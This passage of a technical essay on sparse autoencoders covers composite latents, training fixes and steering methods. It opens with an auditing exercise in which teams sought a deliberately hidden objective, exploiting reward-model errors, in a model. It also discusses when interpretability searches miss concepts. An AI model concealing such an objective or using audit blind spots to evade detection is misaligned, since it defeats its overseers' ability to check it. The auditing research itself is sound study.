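| Team | What it could use | Researcher-hours until discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model, training data, SAEs | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model, training data, SAEs | 31 |
| 3 | Model, training data, no SAEs | 10 |
| 4 | Only conversations with the model | Not found after more than 70 |

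Team 1's time makes SAEs look faster than they were, because the organisers created the team after seeing its result. Teams 1 and 2 started as one team, and when one member found the documents after 90 minutes, the organisers made that person a separate team.

That auditor had given the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which latents fired. One of them fired on text about errors of reward models, and its top examples led to the documents. The auditor checked almost 200 latents before finding it, because the search covered only the sentence's full stop. In a later analysis with an SAE of a million latents, a latent of this kind ranked 6th at a better-chosen token and 37th when the researchers summed its activations over the whole sentence.

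The SAE learned at least one latent for such errors in general, perhaps because the invented documents often describe them as one phenomenon. It could have learned a separate composite for each of the 52 errors, which involved recipes, computer code, poems and many other contexts. The general latent also fired in contexts where the model was exploiting an error without mentioning it, and at 96% of the markers that open the assistant's turn in a set of ordinary chats.

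The concept wasn't especially rare either. The documents made up about 450 of the 4.5 million text sequences given to the teams (0.01%), but they discussed the subject at length. A concept that appears only in passing, in many different contexts, would be harder to find.

Team 2's method could also help with composites. The team found a latent that fired when the model abruptly changed the subject, for example to recommend a film, and then examined latents with similar decoder directions. Many of these fired in related situations. Composites that share an attribute also have similar directions, so the method could lead from a "deceptive sales pitch" latent to a "deceptive diplomacy" latent.

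The SAE's training data also affected the search. During the exercise, 3.4% of it came from the model's later training, which includes chats. The researchers found afterwards that SAEs trained without this portion had better latents for reward model errors. They suggest that even a little chat data may merge different aspects of the assistant into general "assistant" latents. If so, an auditor could miss a concept because of what else was in the SAE's training data.

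A much simpler method, semantic search, would also have found the documents. It ranks documents by how similar their meaning is to a query, and when the researchers used Team 1's sentence as the query, one of the invented documents came 20th. Semantic search doesn't use the audited model, so Team 1's success doesn't show that the SAE revealed hidden knowledge. The SAE did have an advantage when the researchers searched with examples of the model's odd behaviour, such as a recipe with unnecessary chocolate. Semantic search usually failed on these, while the relevant latents were often active.

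### What an empty search is worth

The exercise doesn't show how to interpret a search that finds nothing, because every team examined a model with a hidden objective. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, which discusses an audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, describes ruling out serious problems that an audit did not find as a major challenge.

An empty search result is weaker evidence that the model lacks a concept if the search often misses concepts that the model represents. Suppose the search never gives false alarms, and an auditor initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model represents the concept. If the search finds 90% of the concepts that the model represents, an empty result lowers that probability to 9%. If it finds half of them, the probability falls only to 33%, and if it finds 20%, only to 44%.

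Auditors could estimate the success rate by searching for concepts they know the model represents. These concepts would have to be about as rare and as varied in context as the concept of interest, because a high success rate for common concepts, such as countries, is weak evidence that a search would find deception.

Using several methods to search the same dictionary is of limited help, because they all fail if the dictionary has no latent for the concept. If the dictionary lacks 20% of the concepts that the model represents, there is still a 17% probability that the model represents a concept that even perfect searches didn't find. An ordinary probe on the activations could lower this probability further, but only if the auditor can supply examples of the concept.

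## Which changes to training or practice reduce the damage?

An ordinary SAE's loss contains no term that favours separate "red" and "square" latents over a single "red square" latent. Some researchers have added such a term, or made training depend on how the model uses its activations. Others leave the dictionary as it is and change how they steer with it.

### A penalty for latents that break into parts

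Levinson trains a meta-SAE alongside the main SAE instead of afterwards. The meta-SAE tries to rebuild each decoder direction *w*ᵢ from a few meta-latents. If the result is *ŵ*ᵢ, latent *i* receives the penalty

*p*ᵢ = exp(−‖*w*ᵢ − *ŵ*ᵢ‖² / σ²)

where σ² sets how quickly the penalty falls as the reconstruction gets worse. The main SAE's loss increases by λ₂ times the average penalty. With σ² = 1 and directions of length 1, the penalty for "red square" is 1 if the meta-SAE rebuilds it perfectly from red and square, 0.61 if it captures only the red half, and 0.37 if it captures nothing.

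Training alternates between the two SAEs. For ten steps, the meta-SAE stays frozen while the main SAE's decoder directions move away from the meta-SAE's current reconstructions of them. For the next five steps, the meta-SAE learns to reconstruct the updated directions.

The penalty doesn't directly favour latents for single attributes, though. If the meta-SAE has a meta-latent for red, it can reconstruct a pure "red" latent perfectly, so that latent also gets a penalty of 1. The penalty on "red" falls only once few other latents contain red. The meta-SAE is much smaller than the main SAE, so its meta-latents are then better used elsewhere.

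On GPT-2 large, Levinson used 20,480 latents and 1,800 meta-latents. The best of nine settings, λ₂ = 0.3 and σ² = 1, lowered the average size of φ, which measures how much latents fire together, by 7.5%. An interpretability score, based on how well a language model can use a latent's description to tell real examples from altered ones, rose by 7.6%, from 0.230 to 0.248 on a scale from −1 to 1. Only 51.6% of latents scored higher than their counterparts in the ordinary SAE.

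The reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. Replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstructions increased the language model's loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for the ordinary SAE.

How much φ falls depends heavily on the baseline. The jointly trained SAE has a φ of about 0.00210, which is only 2% below the average of four other ordinary SAEs that Levinson trained.

On Gemma 2 9B, the same setting raised the interpretability score by 8.6%, but the other five settings showed no clear gain. The changes in φ were small and mixed. Levinson describes these SAEs as not fully converged and the results as directional.

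The latents that Levinson presents as successes are polysemantic, not composite. "Let", for example, introduces a suggestion ("let's go"), a change of topic ("let me now turn to") or a permission. Splitting such a latent may well be useful, but it doesn't show that the method would split "red square". The new latents also have lower interpretability scores, on average, than the ones they replaced:

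| Word | Score of the original latent | Scores of the new latents |
|---|---|---|
| "too" | 0.73 | 0.68, 0.17 |
| "let" | 0.64 | 0.65, 0.27, 0.50 |
| "cookies" | 0.49 | 0.55, 0.35, 0.54 |
| "flash" | 0.60 | 0.36, 0.73 |

Levinson names steering as a reason for wanting atomic latents, but reports no steering or circuit experiments.

### Dictionaries inside dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues train Matryoshka SAEs so that the early part of the dictionary can reconstruct activations without the rest. One SAE with 65,536 latents contains five nested dictionaries: the first 2,048 latents, the first 6,144, and so on up to the full set. Each dictionary reconstructs the activation separately, and the loss adds up the five reconstruction errors.

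A nested dictionary of six latents can reconstruct the activations for all nine combinations of three colours and three shapes if each latent represents a single colour or shape. If each latent instead represents a combination, such as "red square", three combinations have no latent. Once "red" and "square" latents fire on every red square, a later "red square" latent would only duplicate what they already reconstruct.

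This works only if one of the nested dictionaries has enough latents for all the individual values but not for all the combinations. With ten colours and ten shapes, that dictionary needs between 20 and 99 latents. With two colours and two shapes, either solution needs only four latents, so nesting doesn't favour the factored one.

Nesting can even create composites. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, point to feature hedging, in which a small nested dictionary merges correlated features. Suppose that 90% of red objects are squares and the smallest dictionary has only one latent for red objects. Writing *r* + 0.9*s* instead of *r* alone reduces that latent's average squared error from 1 to 0.19.

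Bussmann and colleagues found weaker signs of composition in Matryoshka SAEs, but their measures of composition are indirect. The reduction in absorption was much larger. With an average of 40 active latents, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a standard BatchTopK SAE.

Matryoshka SAEs also clearly outperformed the six other designs in two intervention tests. The first, which resembles the experiment with professors and nurses by Marks and colleagues, measured whether ablating latents for gender made classifiers better at identifying professions. The second measured whether ablating the latents for one class made only that class's classifier worse.

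A composite such as "female nurse" should lower the first score, so the improvement is some of the best evidence that a change in training reduces side effects. But it could also come from the large drop in absorption. The second test could miss the same composite if the classes were professions, because ablating "female nurse" would harm only the nurse classifier. Both tests measure effects on classifiers, not on the language model's output.

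Matryoshka SAEs explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for BatchTopK, and took about 50% longer to train. In models trained only on chess or Othello, where researchers know many of the true features, Matryoshka SAEs matched those features about as well as other designs at low L0 and slightly worse at high L0.

### Keeping decoder directions apart

Korznikov and colleagues penalise similarity between latents directly. For each latent, they square its highest cosine similarity with any other latent, then add the average of these squares to the loss with a weight of 0.25. Comparing every pair would be too slow, so at each step they divide the dictionary into random blocks of about 8,000 latents and compare only within blocks.

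In the worked example, the new penalty is zero for the factored dictionary and 0.25 × 0.5² = 0.0625 for the composite one. An L1 penalty favours the composite dictionary by 0.59λ, so the new penalty outweighs it if λ is below about 0.11. In a TopK SAE with *k* = 2, both dictionaries reconstruct perfectly, so the factored one has the lower loss because of the new penalty. With *k* = 1, the factored dictionary has a reconstruction error of 1, far more than the 0.0625 difference in the new penalty.

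On Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 70 active latents, the method reduced absorption by 65% and composition by 15% compared with traditional SAEs. It also improved performance on the test with gender and profession by 6%. Korznikov and colleagues describe the results on the other tasks, including RAVEL, the benchmark for side effects, as on par. The SAEs explained slightly less variance than BatchTopK SAEs but about 2% more than Matryoshka SAEs.

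Here composition means a rate calculated with a meta-SAE. This is better evidence than nearest-neighbour similarity, which *Tree SAE* also uses to measure composition. An SAE trained to reduce similarity will do well on that measure whatever its latents represent. Nearest-neighbour similarity fell by about 63% from the BatchTopK level, but composition fell by only 15%. One possible reason is that latents can share components without being very similar. For example, two latents that each combine four equally strong attributes and share one have a cosine similarity of only 0.25.

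*C²R* (2026) describes this penalty as uniform and proposes one that also depends on how strongly the latents fire, to protect rare latents from being destroyed early in training. Adding it to Korznikov and colleagues' method improved the results further.

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, connect similarity to steering. They derive an upper limit on how far the result of changing one latent can differ from an ideal, isolated change. If the change has size δ, the part of the limit that depends on it grows with

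δ² · Σ (*w*ₖ·*w*ⱼ)²

where *w*ⱼ is the direction of the changed latent and the sum covers all the other latents *k*. In a dictionary of nine composites, "red square" has a similarity of 0.5 with four others, so this expression equals δ². In the factored dictionary, it is zero.

However, the calculation treats the latents as the true concepts. If "red square" were the only latent containing any red or square, it would be perpendicular to all the others and the expression would again be zero, but steering with it would still change colour and shape together.

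Miller and colleagues trained an SAE with an orthogonality penalty, inserted it into Gemma 2 2B, and then fine-tuned the language model around it. While the model solved maths problems, they swapped out the latents that represent first names. When they replaced the "Mike" latent with one for the prefix "aqua", the model wrote about Aquaman and still reached the right answer. They report that the penalty made such swaps more isolated, without a significant loss of accuracy on ordinary maths problems. But the SAE describes a model that they altered to fit it, a serious drawback for anyone who wants to understand or audit the original.

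### Choosing latents one after another

A standard SAE encoder calculates the strengths of all latents at once. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) instead builds an SAE around *matching pursuit*, an older algorithm that picks the latent most similar to the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the search on what remains. This suits hierarchies because the encoder can first subtract the contribution of a "punctuation mark" latent and then pick a latent for what distinguishes a comma.

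The algorithm doesn't help with "red square". If a dictionary contains "red", "square" and "red square", their inner products with *r* + *s* are 1, 1 and √2, so the algorithm picks the composite first and nothing remains to explain. With only the "red" and "square" latents, it would need two steps.

The study's main experiments used an artificial hierarchy of 20 concepts and several vision models, and it did not test conjunctions of independent attributes. In the artificial hierarchy, the new SAE recovered both the separation between levels and the similarities within them, while the standard and Matryoshka SAEs each lost one of the two. On the vision models, the new SAE's latents overlapped more across the whole dictionary than those of standard SAEs, but latents active on the same input overlapped less. A nearest-neighbour measure would therefore make the new SAE look more composite, perhaps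 wrongly.

The researchers present the design as a tool for studying hierarchies, not as a generally better SAE, and warn that it may be a poor match for flat or categorical structure, like that of colours and shapes. The encoder also has to search the dictionary again for every latent it adds.

### Training on what the model does

All of these SAEs learn only from activations, except the one that Miller and colleagues built into a model. Two models with identical activations may use them differently. A transcoder also learns from what the model does next, because it is trained to imitate part of the network. An end-to-end SAE is trained to keep the model's final output the same when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation.

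This helps when the later computation uses only one of the combined features, but not when it uses each of them separately. If it uses only colour, a "red" latent produces the right output for every red object. "Red square" and "red circle" latents would produce the same output with more latents and no gain in sparsity, so the incentive for composites disappears. If the later computation uses colour and shape separately, one "red square" latent can produce both effects, whereas a factored dictionary needs a "red" latent and a "square" latent. The sparsity penalty then favours the composite, as it does in an ordinary SAE.

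The Apollo researchers concede this point for ordinary transcoders, and they also doubt that end-to-end SAEs in their current form solve the problem. They suggest, among other things, penalising the number of connections between latents in different layers, which would favour latents for single attributes if the model uses those attributes separately. But one of the researchers reported that a related approach, making attributions sparse, was very sensitive to its settings and hard to train.

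Martin-Linares and Ling train a Matryoshka SAE, estimate how much each latent in its smallest nested dictionary affects the language model's next-token loss, and keep the smallest set that accounts for 90% of the total effect. They then freeze the encoder directions of these latents and retrain the rest of the SAE. After seven rounds on Gemma-2-2B, 197 latents had survived the final selections, and SAEs built around them did better on several benchmark measures.

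This favours latents that affect the model's output, but a composite can affect it just as much as a single attribute. If the output depends only on red, the "red" and "red square" latents each contribute 1 when the input is a red square. Martin-Linares and Ling themselves note that Matryoshka latents can still be composite.

Parameter decomposition tries to divide a model's weights into simple parts. In the example, a unit that reads only red has the weight vector *r*, while a unit that detects red squares has *r* + *s*. The two models therefore have different weights even though their activations are identical. Gradients provide similar information, because the gradient of the first unit is *r* on every input.

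Apollo Research was working on parameter decomposition in 2025. A network has far more weights than activations at any one layer, which makes the search for parts much harder. Weights alone also don't show what a part means, because a reader who knows that a unit separates A from B still needs inputs to find out what A and B are. The argument for parameter decomposition is strong in the worked example, but that isn't evidence that it reduces composites in a large language model.

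### Steering with a better vector

People who use SAEs often can't retrain them. Besides subtracting or averaging composites, they can fit a steering vector to a list of desired changes in the latents. In the example with two colours and two shapes, the list might ask for equal increases in "red square" and "red circle" and no change in the two blue latents, all measured before the encoder's cut-off at zero. The shortest vector that raises the two red latents by √2 is

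¾*r* − ¼*b* + ¼*s* + ¼*c*.

It raises red by 1 relative to blue and doesn't favour either shape, even though no latent in the dictionary stands for red alone.

The quality of the result depends on the list. If the list specifies an increase in "red square" and no change in the other three latents, no vector can produce those changes, because the encoder adds a colour part and a shape part. The closest fit raises "red square" by three quarters of the requested amount, raises "red circle" and "blue square" by a quarter each, and lowers "blue circle" by a quarter, so it changes colour and shape equally.

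Fitting a vector therefore requires knowing which latents share an attribute and, in a language model, many runs to measure how the vector changes latents in later layers. Multi-task DAS, the supervised method that performed best in Huang and colleagues' evaluation on RAVEL, applies the same principle to labelled attributes instead of latents.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, from August 2026, proposes a method that is easier to apply. It starts with latents that an existing method ranks highly and adds lower-ranked latents with similar decoder directions, giving less weight to less similar ones. The paper's stated aim is to recover the pieces of split concepts, not to cancel the unwanted parts of composites.

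It can do some of the latter, depending on which neighbours it finds. With three colours and three shapes, "red square" is equally similar to the other two red shapes and the other two squares. Adding all four at half weight doubles both red and square, so they remain mixed in the same proportion as before. If the ranking has already excluded the blue and green squares, adding the two red neighbours at half weight doubles red and leaves square at its original strength.

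The study compared success rates, in percent, on three tasks: making a model choose between conflicting sources of knowledge, changing the sentiment of its text, and making the text less toxic. For the SAE rows, the table takes the best of four ways of ranking latents on each task:

| Model and method | Knowledge conflicts | Sentiment | Less toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama2-7B** | | | |
| Difference between average activations | 63.6 | 45.0 | 67.9 |
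| Probe direction | 65.4 | 47.6 | 71.4 |
| SAE latents | 70.0 | 65.6 | 80.8 |
| SAE latents with neighbours | 71.3 | 66.9 | 85.3 |
| **Gemma-2-2B** | | | |
| Difference between average activations | 60.3 | 42.5 | 70.8 |
| Probe direction | 42.4 | 44.8 | 63.5 |
| SAE latents | 59.8 | 50.0 | 73.8 |
| SAE latents with neighbours | 60.1 | 50.5 | 75.5 |

Adding neighbours raised the success rate in all 24 comparisons, by 0.02 to 4.5 percentage points, and by 1.4 on average. Fluency hardly changed. The method adds two settings, the size of the candidate pool and the number of neighbours per latent. The study measured only success and fluency, so we don't know whether side effects became smaller.

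The rows without SAE latents use supervised directions, which researchers can calculate if they know the concept in advance and have examples of it. These directions did worse than SAE latents in most of these comparisons, but supervised methods did better on RAVEL, which also counts unwanted changes. A method that changes more can score higher than another on success rate but lower on RAVEL.

Supervised directions avoid the SAE's composites, but they can acquire the same fault from the examples. If the red and blue examples have the same mix of shapes, the difference between their average activations is exactly *r* − *b*. If 90% of the red examples are squares and 90% of the blue ones are circles, the difference is

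*r* − *b* + 0.8(*s* − *c*)

and steering with it changes the shape too. The cost is therefore a balanced set of labelled examples for every concept. Nobody can prepare such a set for a concept they haven't thought of, and Martin-Linares and Ling consider the discovery of such concepts the clearest advantage of SAEs.

### When the combination is real

The main objection to separating latents is that a model may itself use some combinations as units, in which case a dictionary without latents for them has the opposite flaw. For example, if the model has its own red-square direction *q*, latents for "red" and "square" leave out a third of the activation's squared length. The SAE could add a latent for *q*, which is perpendicular to the other two, but it would then need three active latents to represent a red square. If only two can be active, the latent for *q* is the most likely to be lost,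 because it is useful only on red squares.

Training that penalizes composite latents could split a latent for Einstein into parts such as "famous", "German" and "scientist". Steering with those parts might produce Max Planck, who also fits all three. A circuit for a question about Einstein's life would have no node for him, and someone searching the dictionary would find no latent for him. Training on a single layer's activations can't show which combinations the model uses, so choosing the strength of the penalty is partly guesswork.

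The penalty may have been too strong in some of Levinson's experiments. It is meant to reduce the average size of φ, but on GPT-2 large, raising λ₂ to 1 made φ 2.6% to 3.8% larger on average than in the ordinary SAE and increased the reconstruction error by 13% to 20%. φ also rose at this setting on Gemma 2 9B. Levinson attributes this to the penalty forcing directions apart even where their overlap reflects real structure in the data. That is plausible, but a penalty this strong could also have made the latents worse in other ways, and Levinson did not check whether the model uses any of the combinations that the penalty broke up.
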